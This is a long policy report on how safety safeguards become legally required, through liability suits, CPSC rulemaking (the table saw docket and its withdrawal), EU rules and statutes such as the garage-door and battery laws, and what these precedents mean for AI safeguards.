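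Kierans and colleagues also think that good safety records lower a company's liability, but Garcia's case gives some reason for caution. Google's researchers had written internal reports on the dangers of its chatbot model, and Google had declined to release it. Conway decided that these reports, as Garcia described them, could support a finding that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Records help a company that acts on what it learns, but a company that finds a problem and releases the product anyway may be in a worse position than one that never looked. This gives careless companies a reason not to look for problems.

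### The new European rules

The European Union has used legislation to settle the question that Conway had to work out from old cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took reasonable care. Claimants can recover damages for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

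The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. These rules would help families who can't see how a chatbot works, and they make it more expensive for a company to omit a safeguard that the AI Act requires.

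Some provisions favour the companies. A product isn't defective merely because a better one is on sale, so a European Osorio couldn't rely on SawStop's existence. He would have to show that people are entitled to expect the brake, or that the law requires it. Under the directive's preamble, information is also not a product. Under the old law, the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. European judges will therefore have to decide, much as Conway did, whether an AI's dangerous answer comes from defective software or is just bad information.

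A company that keeps control of its software, as chatbot makers usually do, remains responsible for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. Liability for open-weight models is less clear. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a product can still be liable for that product. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, so a company that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and sold access to it would probably be liable for the resulting harm.

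## Asking a regulator to write a rule

A successful lawsuit makes one company pay for leaving out a safeguard, while a regulator's rule can require the safeguard on every new product. Anyone can ask the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for such a rule at almost no cost, and Gass did so before he had a saw to sell. CPSC then has to gather enough evidence to defend the rule in court, and it has rarely gathered enough since 1981.

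### The steps and the findings

A rule under the Consumer Product Safety Act can go through six steps:

1. Petition. Someone asks for a rule, and the commissioners vote on whether to take the matter up.
2. Advance notice. CPSC describes the hazard and asks for information, including whether a voluntary standard could deal with it. Congress made this step compulsory in 1981 and optional in 2008.
3. Proposal. CPSC publishes a draft rule with a first estimate of its costs and benefits.
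4. Comments. Anyone can object or add evidence, in writing or at a hearing.
5. Final rule. The commissioners vote again, and CPSC publishes its final analysis, its answers to the comments and the findings that the Act requires.
6. Court review. Anyone the rule harms has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The Act also requires CPSC to issue a rule or withdraw the proposal within 60 days of proposing it (*15 USC 2058*). CPSC can extend this deadline for good cause if it publishes its reasons, and the first table saw proposal stayed open for more than eight years.

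Before it issues a rule, CPSC has to consider how serious the risk is, how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how to limit the damage to competition and manufacturing. It must then find that:

- the rule, including its effective date, is reasonably necessary to reduce or eliminate an unreasonable risk of injury;
- the rule is in the public interest;
- any voluntary standard the industry has adopted is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, or too few companies are likely to follow it;
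- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

Adler thought the fourth finding allowed costs to slightly exceed benefits, though as far as he knew the agency had always insisted on a net benefit. The last finding gives opponents the most room to object, because they can keep suggesting cheaper alternatives and the agency has to explain why each one would fail. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the agency's updated analysis of the effects on small firms "still deficient" and asked for another.

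### How many rules CPSC has finished

In *Statement of Robert S. Adler, Commissioner* (2019), Adler counted about 24 safety rules in CPSC's first eight years. In 1981 Congress added the advance notice and several of the findings to the rulemaking procedure. Over the next 38 years, by his count, the agency completed ten rules under the new procedure, only one of them in the last decade of that period.

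CPSC has since finished at least four more rules, on small magnets, dressers that tip over, window cords and adult bed rails, bringing the total to about 14 in 45 years. A court struck down the window-cord rule, and the agency soon replaced the dresser rule with an industry standard under a new law.

Adler blamed the 1981 amendments for the slowdown and said they had not made the rules better. But CPSC was already struggling before 1981. It had planned to issue 100 mandatory standards between 1977 and 1982 but had issued only three by 1978, according to *Back-Door Rulemaking*, a 1984 article in the magazine *Regulation*. Adler's total for those years is larger, probably because it includes rules under other laws that the agency enforces.

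A comparison within the agency is better evidence for his argument. A 2008 law gave CPSC a simpler procedure for products such as cribs and strollers, and by 2019 the agency had written about 20 standards under it. In roughly the same period, it wrote one rule under the older procedure. The 20 standards also had other advantages, since Congress had ordered the agency to write them and most started from an existing voluntary standard. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the findings required under the older procedure matter a lot.

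CPSC is also small. In 2019 it had 539 staff and a budget of $127 million to cover roughly 15,000 types of product.

### Twenty-two years of the table saw docket

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Petition to advance notice | 8 years 6 months |
| Advance notice to first proposal | 5 years 7 months |
| First proposal to revised proposal | 6 years 6 months |
| Revised proposal to withdrawal | 1 year 11 months |

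The longest wait came before CPSC opened a rulemaking. Adler mentions changes in the agency's membership and the loss of a quorum "at a critical point". Later the agency waited for the UL panel to vote and for its own staff to produce a usable injury study.

The requirement changed little in that time. Gass petitioned for saws that would cut a person no deeper than an eighth of an inch (3.2 millimetres) at an approach speed of one foot per second. CPSC eventually proposed a limit of 3.5 millimetres at one metre per second, more than three times the speed.

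The advance notice drew about 1,600 comments, and Mohorovic pointed out that 92 percent of them opposed a mandatory rule. That is weak evidence of what saw users in general wanted, because people who expect to pay more for a tool are more likely to comment than people who might one day lose a finger. CPSC has to respond to the arguments in the comments but doesn't have to count them as votes. Consumer groups also wrote in support, including the Consumer Federation of America (2024), which commented on the revised proposal.

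The commissioners approved the first proposal by three votes to two on 27 April 2017. Mohorovic, who voted against it, argued that the risk from a table saw is serious but reasonable, and that the Act lets CPSC regulate only unreasonable risks. He borrowed a seven-part test from a speech by David Pittle, one of the agency's first commissioners.

| A risk is reasonable if the buyer | Mohorovic's answer for table saws |
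|---|---|
| A. knows the product carries a risk | A spinning blade is an obvious hazard |
| B. understands how likely an injury is | Touching the blade makes injury certain, and woodworkers know about kickback |
| C. understands how bad it could be | Anyone can see that a blade that cuts wood can cut a hand |
| D. has advice on coping with the risk | Saws come with guards, instructions and warnings |
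| E. cannot get the same benefits more safely at the same cost or less | Active injury mitigation (AIM) would more than double the price of the cheapest saws |
| F. would not pay more to reduce the danger | Saws with AIM are on sale, and most buyers choose others |
| G. accepts the risk voluntarily to get the benefits | This follows from the first six |

His answer to B is the weakest. B concerns how likely an accident is, but he mostly described what happens once a hand touches the blade. CPSC's figures imply that about one saw in 300 sends somebody to an emergency department each year, or roughly one in 30 over ten years. Most buyers probably don't know that. Adler made a similar point, comparing the kind of knowledge Mohorovic described to knowing "that a plane can fall from the sky".

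Condition E is easy to meet, because nearly every safeguard costs something. Condition F is harder to dismiss, because people were turning down the safer saws. Adler replied that customers often ignore safety until the law requires it. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, and the campaign failed.

Pittle himself rejected Mohorovic's use of his test. According to Adler, he "vigorously disputes" that table saws pass it. By 2017 he had spent four and a half years on a UL committee trying to get AIM into the voluntary standard.

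Each side can find support in the case law. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive* (1978), a case about swimming pool slides, a federal appeals court wrote that people who have accurate information and still take a risk may well be acting reasonably. Two years later, in a challenge to a lawn mower rule, the same court held in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Gee, 1980) that CPSC may count injuries from foreseeable misuse, such as removing a shield. The court accepted that an informed choice can make a risk reasonable and gave the example of sharp knives, because a blunt knife would be safe but useless. A saw with AIM still cuts wood, so the knife example doesn't help Mohorovic much. His argument is stronger as a view of how far government should go than as a reading of the Act.

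Adler also argued that a risk can become unreasonable when someone invents a way to reduce it. Parents once had to accept cribs with widely spaced slats, but nobody would defend selling one now. He noted that table saws caused nearly a fifth of all reported amputations from consumer products, more than any other product the agency covers.

The commissioners approved the revised proposal on 18 October 2023 by three votes to one, according to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023). Alex Hoehn-Saric, Richard Trumka Jr. and Mary Boyle voted for it. Trumka complained that giving manufacturers three years' notice would mean another 150,000 injuries, and suggested that the rule could take effect 30 days after the agency finished it. Feldman voted against the proposal, saying that the agency didn't know the status of most of SawStop's patents or the terms for licensing them, and that the proposal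 was not ready for public comment.

### The withdrawal

In May 2025 President Trump fired Hoehn-Saric, Trumka and Boyle, the three commissioners who had voted for the revised proposal. That left Feldman, by then the acting chairman, and Douglas Dziak. On 20 August the agency announced it would withdraw the table saw proposal and several others. Two days later Dziak resigned, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*.

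The August announcement gave reasons for the whole group of rules. In CPSC (2025), Feldman said the agency would not spend limited resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The agency also mentioned proposals that had sat unfinished for years. That is true of the table saw rule, though CPSC itself caused much of the delay.

In January 2026, CPSC gave a reason for the withdrawal that was specific to table saws. CPSC (2026) listed the withdrawal among Feldman's achievements and said the rule would have required "a single patented active-injury-mitigation technology", giving a foreign patent holder a near monopoly at great cost to small businesses, contractors and hobbyists. The claim about a required technology is wrong, since the proposal set a limit on the depth of cut and named no technology. The concern about a monopoly was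 better founded, because SawStop held more than 100 related patents. It had pledged to license its technology once CPSC issued a rule, but Feldman had pointed out in 2023 that the agency didn't know what terms SawStop would offer.

The Act allows CPSC to withdraw a proposal if it determines that the rule is not reasonably necessary or not in the public interest. In its Federal Register notice, CPSC said that it no longer intends to issue final rules on these subjects. It did not state either determination, or discuss the injury figures or the estimated net benefit of more than $1 billion a year. To finish the rule, CPSC would have had to make several findings and support each with evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in a notice of about two pages that also covers three other proposals.

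In the National Consumers League's *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk*, the league's Daniel Greene said the agency had acted out of "politics and cruelty" and called on Congress to require the safeguards by law. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* contrasted the decision with the agency's own estimate of about 29,000 emergency visits a year. In *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards*, the league also criticised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, for recommending that the agency drop the rule, and argued that the rule favoured no particular technology.

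Politics explains the timing fairly well. The agency announced no new injury study that weakened the case for the rule, and the vote changed because the President removed the majority. But Feldman had already raised the patent problem in 2023, when he was outvoted, so he didn't come up with it later as an excuse. When a safety rule needs the support of several commissions in a row, any election in between could stop it.

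### A mower rule that survived and a window-cord rule that did not

CPSC has previously required a machine to stop its blade, in a February 1979 standard for walk-behind power mowers. The operator has to hold down a control on the handle to keep the blade turning, and the blade must stop within three seconds of the operator letting go. The mowers' blades were injuring about 77,000 people a year, and CPSC expected the standard to prevent about 46,500 injuries a year.

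The three-second limit came from experiments in which people let go of a mower handle and reached for the blade. In one, with five subjects, people took 2.81 seconds on average when they moved directly but without hurrying, and 1.79 seconds when they hurried. A hand could therefore reach the blade before it stopped. A consumer advocate asked the court for a limit of two seconds or less, while the manufacturers said three was too strict. Gee upheld the three-second limit, reasoning that a faster stop would have cost more and that a standard doesn't have to protect everyone as long as it makes the product safer.

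Manufacturers also complained that the rule was really a design requirement, because only a few designs could stop a blade that fast. The court disagreed, because makers could disconnect and brake the blade or stop the engine, and could choose among several kinds of brake. Unlike the saw makers, the mower makers didn't have to deal with one competitor's patents.

CPSC lost on one requirement, that mowers pass a test with an artificial foot at the chute where the grass comes out. Gee threw it out for lack of evidence that such injuries were likely, since CPSC's study of 36 foot injuries included only one at the chute. Yet he upheld a strength test for the rear shields without any count of injuries from broken shields, because everyone agreed that the shields were necessary and a weak one would obviously not protect anybody. An agency thus needs good numbers to show that a hazard exists, but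 has more freedom in choosing the remedy.

The blade-stop requirement took effect in 1982, after Congress had made it easier for manufacturers to comply with mowers that stop the engine. Adler later listed mowers among the products with dramatic drops in injuries, though he didn't give the agency all the credit.

The window-cord rule went faster and failed. Young children can strangle in the cords of blinds and shades, and an industry standard had largely removed dangerous cords from ready-made products in 2018 but not from custom ones. CPSC proposed to close that gap in January 2022 and issued a final rule in November, by a unanimous vote. The manufacturers sued, and the court suspended the rule before it took effect. Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, then struck it down for three reasons:

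- CPSC had estimated the benefits from 209 deaths and near-strangulations but did not publish the reports on them during the rulemaking. The trade association got about a third of them, heavily blacked out, by filing freedom-of-information requests.
- It had calculated the costs from the prices of ready-made blinds, although the rule covered only custom ones, which cost more.
- It gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters said this was too short, and the agency's own staff recommended one or two years. CPSC relied on a single manufacturer who said 180 days was plenty.

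Pan also found several arithmetic errors, including a table that listed 54.4 percent of 134,867 as zero, and told the agency to be more careful.

Seven weeks later CPSC published its revised table saw proposal, whose summary table overstated the net benefits. The error didn't change the conclusion, but a court might have been less tolerant of it the second time. The agency would also have needed to publish enough of SawStop's activation records for opponents to check them. Trumka wanted the rule to take effect in 30 days, which would have been very hard to defend after the window-cord ruling. Even the three years that staff wanted required a finding of good cause, because the Act normally limits the delay to 180 days.

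The ruling was encouraging on the question that worried CPSC most, which was whether a voluntary standard was enough. Pan rejected the blind makers' claim that theirs was. She accepted the agency's reasoning that customers could leave off a device that holds the cord taut, and wrote that "substantial evidence is not a high bar". Saw users similarly remove modular guards, so CPSC would probably have won on this point for saws too, despite the awkward results of its Special Study.

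In August 2022, while the rule was pending, window-blind makers approved their own stricter standard for custom products, due to take effect in June 2024. They might have done so anyway, but a rule that seems likely to pass gives an industry a good reason to act first.

### US agencies and AI

No US agency has a general power to set safety requirements for AI models. Several can reach particular products or particular kinds of harm.

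CPSC covers "consumer products", which the Act defines as articles made or distributed for people to use at home, at school, in recreation and so on. A talking toy with a built-in chatbot plainly fits that definition, though CPSC's rules mostly deal with physical dangers such as battery fires. The definition probably doesn't cover a chatbot on a website. Judge Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product under Florida's liability law, but that doesn't extend CPSC's powers. In its list of achievements for 2025, the agency mentions AI only as a tool for spotting suspicious shipments.

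The FTC can reach nearly every AI company that sells to the public. It can act against deceptive claims and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This authority suits crisis response and age checks, since a child can't easily avoid the harm from a badly designed AI companion. It suits misuse filters less well, because most victims of an attack would have had no dealings with the company.

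In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the chatbots' effects on children. Such orders gather information but don't require any safeguard. The FTC can also write rules against unfair practices, but first it has to show that a practice is widespread, publish an advance notice and offer a hearing. This procedure is about as slow as CPSC's. The FTC more often brings individual cases, and a later commission can undo the results. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

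Regulators of particular industries have firmer powers over a narrower area:

| Agency | What it can reach | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Software sold to diagnose or treat illness | Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Driving software | Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add checks that drivers were paying attention |
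| Federal Communications Commission | Automated phone calls | It ruled in February 2024 that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices |

Of these cases, the Tesla recall is the closest to a mandate for an AI safeguard. The agency investigated for more than two years, but Tesla could then deliver the remedy as a software update, which isn't possible for a table saw brake. A few months later, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

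None of these agencies could require a misuse filter on a general-purpose model. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025. As of late 2026, no federal agency seems to have written a general rule requiring any of the five AI safeguards.

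An agency with the power to write such a rule would find the mower case useful. Gee wrote that even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury can be an unreasonable risk if the rule reduces it effectively without making the product much more expensive or much less useful. The argument for filters against biological weapons follows this reasoning quite closely. He also required the risk to be real and not speculative, so the agency would need test results showing what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

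Those results would be hard to publish. Pan required CPSC to open its most important evidence to criticism, but a detailed test of whether a model can help with weapons could itself help an attacker, and developers treat much of their safety data as a trade secret. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment. Pan did allow agencies to black out sensitive details. A regulator could publish its methods and totals and let independent experts see the rest, though no court seems to have decided whether that would be enough for an AI rule.

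### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has authority over general-purpose AI models that US agencies lack. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of these models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce any "systemic risks" they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

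On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it taken off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

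The EU AI Act is much closer to a misuse-filter mandate than anything in the United States. The European Commission could judge that a particular model's filter is too weak without first proving that filters in general pass a cost-benefit test. But the Act doesn't say how well a filter must work. A code of practice, published in July 2025 after about ten months of drafting, leaves developers to decide which risks they consider acceptable and explain why. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

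The Commission doesn't seem to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market in its first four months with enforcement powers, which ended in early December 2026. Its main achievement so far is the code, which at least gives its staff something specific to compare a company's conduct with. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Slow rules and frequent releases

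OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A developer that released a new model every four months would release about 67 between Gass's petition and the withdrawal. Even CPSC's hurried window-cord rule would have taken about seventeen months from proposal to effective date, enough time for four models.

A rule that takes years to write can still be useful if it requires a result that doesn't depend on the current design. The finger probe would have worked as well for testing a 2004 saw as a 2023 one. A limit on how long an AI agent may keep running after someone presses stop could also outlast changes in design. A fixed list of forbidden prompts would be out of date before the comment period closed, so a rule on filters would have to require testing each new model with new attacks and let the regulator update the test method.

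The Food and Drug Administration lets a maker of medical software get advance approval for a plan that describes which changes it will make and how it will test them. The maker can then update the product within that plan without asking again. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's testing plan and check that each release followed it, but it would need a way to stop the release of a model whose new abilities went beyond the plan.

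Agencies move fastest when they apply a law they already have. The Federal Communications Commission ruled on AI voices less than three weeks after voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It had already been studying the question for a few months, and it only had to decide that a 1991 law on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI-generated ones. US agencies have no comparable law to interpret for misuse filters or halt controls.

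## Asking a legislature to require it

A legislature can require a safeguard without making the findings that slowed CPSC on table saws. Congress set a requirement for garage door openers in 1990, and the first part took effect 46 days after the president signed it. The European Union, China and several US states have adopted laws or rules on AI safeguards since 2024, but none requires a result as specific as the 3.5-millimetre limit on cut depth in the table saw proposal.

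### Writing the requirement or adopting a standard

A legislature can write a requirement directly into a statute. Reese's Law, enacted in 2022, requires child-resistant packaging for the small round batteries that children swallow. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries* (2023) explains that this requirement took effect about six months after President Biden signed the act, without any rule from CPSC.

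A statute can also order an agency to adopt a voluntary standard that already exists or is nearly finished. The agency then checks whether the standard meets the conditions Congress listed, but doesn't have to make the usual findings about costs and alternatives. Congress used this method for toys in a 2008 act that made the industry's standard mandatory 180 days after enactment. The act also ordered CPSC to issue standards for at least two kinds of nursery product every six months, each roughly the same as the voluntary standard or stricter.

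Writing the requirement into the statute works well when the requirement is simple, but the legislature must pass another act to change the wording. Adopting a standard leaves the tests to engineers and makes updating easier. When a standards body revises a standard for nursery products, the revision becomes law after 180 days unless CPSC objects within the first 90. But this also gives whoever controls the standard a good deal of control over the law.

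### Garage door openers

An automatic garage door opener can pin a small child to the floor if its motor keeps pushing after the heavy door hits the child. CPSC (1991) knew of 46 children aged two to 14 who died this way between March 1982 and December 1990. A medical study, *Automatic garage door openers*, counted at least 85 US children who had died or suffered permanent brain injury since 1974.

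UL first published UL 325, its standard for garage door openers, in 1973. By May 1988 the standard required a closing door to reverse after hitting something, but no federal law required manufacturers to follow it.

On 5 October 1988, two children died in separate garage door accidents in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. *New Federal Law Targets Garage Door Openers* (Wadsworth, 2007), a trade magazine article, traces the federal law on garage door openers to that day. Shawn Bartsch, a Minnesota lawyer, campaigned for a state law. The bill met no opposition and went from introduction to signature in six weeks in early 1990. Gerry Sikorski, a Minnesota congressman, introduced a similar federal bill that May, and President George H. W. Bush signed it as part of a larger act on 16 November.

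The act worked in two stages. The first required openers made from 1 January 1991 to meet the 1988 version of UL 325. Under that standard, a closing door had to reverse within two seconds of touching a two-inch block on the floor, and reopen within 30 seconds if it had not fully closed. Like the table saw brake, the reversal acts only after contact.

For the second stage, Congress wanted an additional form of protection on openers made from 1993 onward. UL had not yet written the requirement, and the act gave it until 1 June 1992 to do so. If UL missed the deadline, CPSC had to write its own requirement by the end of October. UL finished five months early, on 31 December 1991. Makers could use a photoelectric sensor, which detects anything that breaks a beam across the doorway, or an edge sensor, which reacts to pressure on the edge of the door.

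The fallback mattered because it kept the industry from blocking the requirement. The saw makers could vote against AIM in UL's panel and keep selling the same saws. If the garage door opener makers had voted down their requirement at UL, CPSC would have written the rule itself.

Opener makers don't seem to have wanted to block Bartsch's proposal. Kelkhoff and Domanski write in *UL 325* (2014) that she discussed it with Colin Willmott of Chamberlain, an opener maker, who then brought in the trade association. Both worked for Chamberlain, so they had a reason to emphasise cooperation, but the lack of opposition in Minnesota supports their account. Makers also had a reason to want a federal law, because California, Minnesota and New York were passing their own sensor requirements and one national design is cheaper than several.

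Later revisions to UL 325's entrapment rules become law unless CPSC objects within 30 days of being notified. This has mostly worked, but it depends on UL sending the notice. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2024), UL did not notify the agency of its 2019 and 2020 revisions. It sent notice in May 2023, after a third revision, and the commissioners accepted all the changes 25 days later. The updated federal text took effect in May 2024. The changes were small, such as repeating one sensor test after 30,000 cycles, so the delay probably did little harm.

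### Did the garage door law save lives?

In *Pilot Impact Assessment of the Inherent and External Entrapment Protection Requirements*, Kapp (2023) compared incidents reported to CPSC in the decades before and after UL added the sensor requirement. Kapp works for UL's standards-writing arm, which publishes UL 325.

| Incidents reported to CPSC | Ten years to the end of 1991 | Ten years from 1992 |
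|---|---|---|
| All garage door incidents | 279 | 366 |
| People trapped | 104 | 66 |
| Deaths among those trapped | 63 | 20 |

Deaths fell by 68 percent while reports of all garage door incidents rose, so a general drop in reporting is unlikely to explain the change. But in CPSC's sample of emergency departments, the number of trapped people rose from eight before 1992 to 24 afterwards, an increase Kapp attributes to the growing number of automatic openers. These numbers are small, and deaths are the better measure because people are more likely to report them.

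The sensors can't explain the whole fall in deaths, though. Kapp notes that an opener may last 20 years or more. If owners replaced the old openers at a steady rate over 20 years, half would still have been in use at the end of the decade, and an average of about three-quarters during it. Even perfect sensors would then have cut deaths by only about a quarter.

Other changes were happening at the same time. The oldest openers were wearing out, and CPSC's *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers* advised families to mount the wall switch as high as practical. The act also required makers to warn the public, which they did in a joint campaign described in CPSC's *Government And Industry Move To Reduce Garage Door Opener Child Entrapment Deaths*. Four states required technicians to test the reversing mechanism whenever they serviced an older opener. The law probably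 produced much of the improvement, but partly through the warnings and the first-stage reversing requirement.

By the late 1990s, few children were dying in garage door accidents. Hooper (2003), in *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents*, found four deaths among children under 15 between December 1996 and December 2001, less than one a year, compared with about five a year from March 1982 to October 1992. Kelkhoff and Domanski say that deaths and serious injuries fell to nearly zero with "properly installed" sensors, but some were installed incorrectly. Some of the later accidents involved new openers. In two cases, one of them fatal, someone had mounted the sensor 21 inches above the floor instead of four to six, so a small child could be under the beam without breaking it.

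Congress left out automatic gates, although UL 325 covers them too. Safety Research & Strategies' *Automatic Gates' Deadly Legacy* points out that the standards for gates are still voluntary.

### Dressers and button batteries

Congress used much the same method twice in 2022. One case involved dressers, which can fall on young children who climb their open drawers. CPSC published its own stability rule on 25 November. Five weeks later, President Biden signed the STURDY Act, which directed the agency to adopt an industry standard instead if a good enough one appeared within 60 days.

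ASTM International, a standards body, approved its revised standard on 1 February 2023. Under the three tests described in CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023), a dresser must stay upright with its drawers open and loaded, under a ten-pound horizontal pull, and with 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer while a block tilts the dresser forward as a carpet would. Parents Against Tip-overs and the main furniture makers' association jointly asked CPSC to adopt the standard. The commissioners adopted it in April by three votes to one, and the agency's own rule never took effect.

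Richard Trumka Jr., who dissented, warned in the title of his statement that the decision increased children's risk of death. The ASTM standard exempts dresser units with less than 3.2 cubic feet of storage, although CPSC staff knew of nonfatal tip-overs of smaller units. CPSC also can't strengthen the standard on its own initiative until after December 2027. But the parents' group wrote that the problem had gone unresolved "for far too long", and accepting a standard the industry supported was probably the faster way to get safer dressers into homes.

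Reese's Law shows that an agency can use this kind of statute to improve a standard. In February 2023 CPSC concluded that none of the existing standards for battery compartments was good enough. It proposed its own requirements, including dropping every product ten times and pressing, twisting and pulling on the compartment. UL then revised its standard substantially and published the new version on 30 August. Nine days later the commissioners voted unanimously to adopt it.

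| Safeguard | Law signed | Requirement takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing garage door | November 1990 | January 1991 | 46 days |
| Garage door sensor | November 1990 | January 1993 | 2 years 2 months |
| Stable dresser | December 2022 | September 2023 | 8 months |
| Secure battery compartment | August 2022 | October 2023, with enforcement from March 2024 | 14 to 19 months |
| Automatic emergency braking | November 2021 | September 2029, or 2031 under a pending proposal | 8 to 10 years |

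### The seat-belt interlock

Congress can also remove a safeguard. From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have an ignition interlock. The car would start only if the driver sat down and then either pulled the belt out more than four inches or fastened it, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). This sequence was meant to stop drivers who had defeated earlier reminders by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

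Drivers complained to Congress in enormous numbers. The White House memo *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974) summarised a bill that banned interlock requirements and continuous buzzers, which President Ford signed on 27 October 1974. Two days later, NHTSA removed the interlock requirement, which had lasted a little over fourteen months. The agency later explained that it had no rules about disconnecting the interlocks already installed in 1974 and 1975 cars.

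The ban went further than repeal because it prevented a safety standard from even allowing a maker to comply by using an interlock. It also limited any required buzzer to eight seconds (U.S. Code, 2009). Congress rewrote the section in 2012 and removed the limit on buzzers, but NHTSA still can't require an interlock (U.S. Code).

The interlock was cheap and would have saved lives if people had tolerated it. But it interfered with every driver on every trip, whereas most families notice a garage door sensor only when something blocks the beam. A safeguard that inconveniences nearly everyone faces much more opposition than you would expect from its price.

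### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent crash and applies a car's brakes. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, that they would install it on at least 95 percent of their vehicles. They reached the final target, for heavier pickups and vans, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

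The pledge required little. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do far better, partly because IIHS has made its published ratings harder to earn.

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to set minimum performance standards for crash-avoidance technology. It didn't name a standard to adopt, and it left the effective date to the department. NHTSA issued its rule in May 2024. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour when a collision with another vehicle is imminent (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

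The carmakers objected to the level of performance the rule required. NHTSA made a few small changes and denied their other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 so that the new administration could reconsider.

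On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency is still taking comments, and the 2029 date stands until it issues a final rule, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is settled. NHTSA said that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

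The delay could lead to more deaths. Over their lifetimes, the cars from one model year should save about as many lives as a fully equipped fleet saves in one year. Based on NHTSA's estimate, two more years of cars below the standard would therefore mean about 720 more deaths if carmakers made no improvements in the meantime. They are improving their systems, so the true figure should be lower.

AEB shows that a safeguard can be on nearly every product while makers and the regulator still disagree about how well it has to work. The voluntary pledge got basic systems into cars years before any rule could have, but those systems didn't perform as well as NHTSA wanted.

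### What the successful laws had in common

The laws on garage doors, dressers and batteries all followed harm to identifiable victims, most of them young children who had no say in buying the product. The number of people harmed mattered less. Garage doors were killing about five children a year when Congress acted, while table saws send around 30,000 people a year to emergency departments and Congress has never required active injury mitigation (AIM) on them.

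In 2012, California's legislature considered Assembly Bill 2218, which would have required AIM on new table saws sold in the state from 2015. The Assembly passed the bill, but it stalled in the state Senate. The bill also had sympathetic victims, since injured woodworkers had been telling their stories for years. But there was no finished test (UL didn't publish its probe procedure until 2017), the large saw makers hadn't agreed to the requirement, and AIM wasn't cheap.

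A finished standard made the dresser law fast, but the other two laws didn't need one. UL hadn't written the garage sensor requirement when Congress passed the 1990 act, and no adequate battery standard existed in 2022. Both laws set a deadline and had an agency that would write a rule if the standards body didn't produce a standard. California could have written a statute the same way, though it would have needed an agency able to write the rule.

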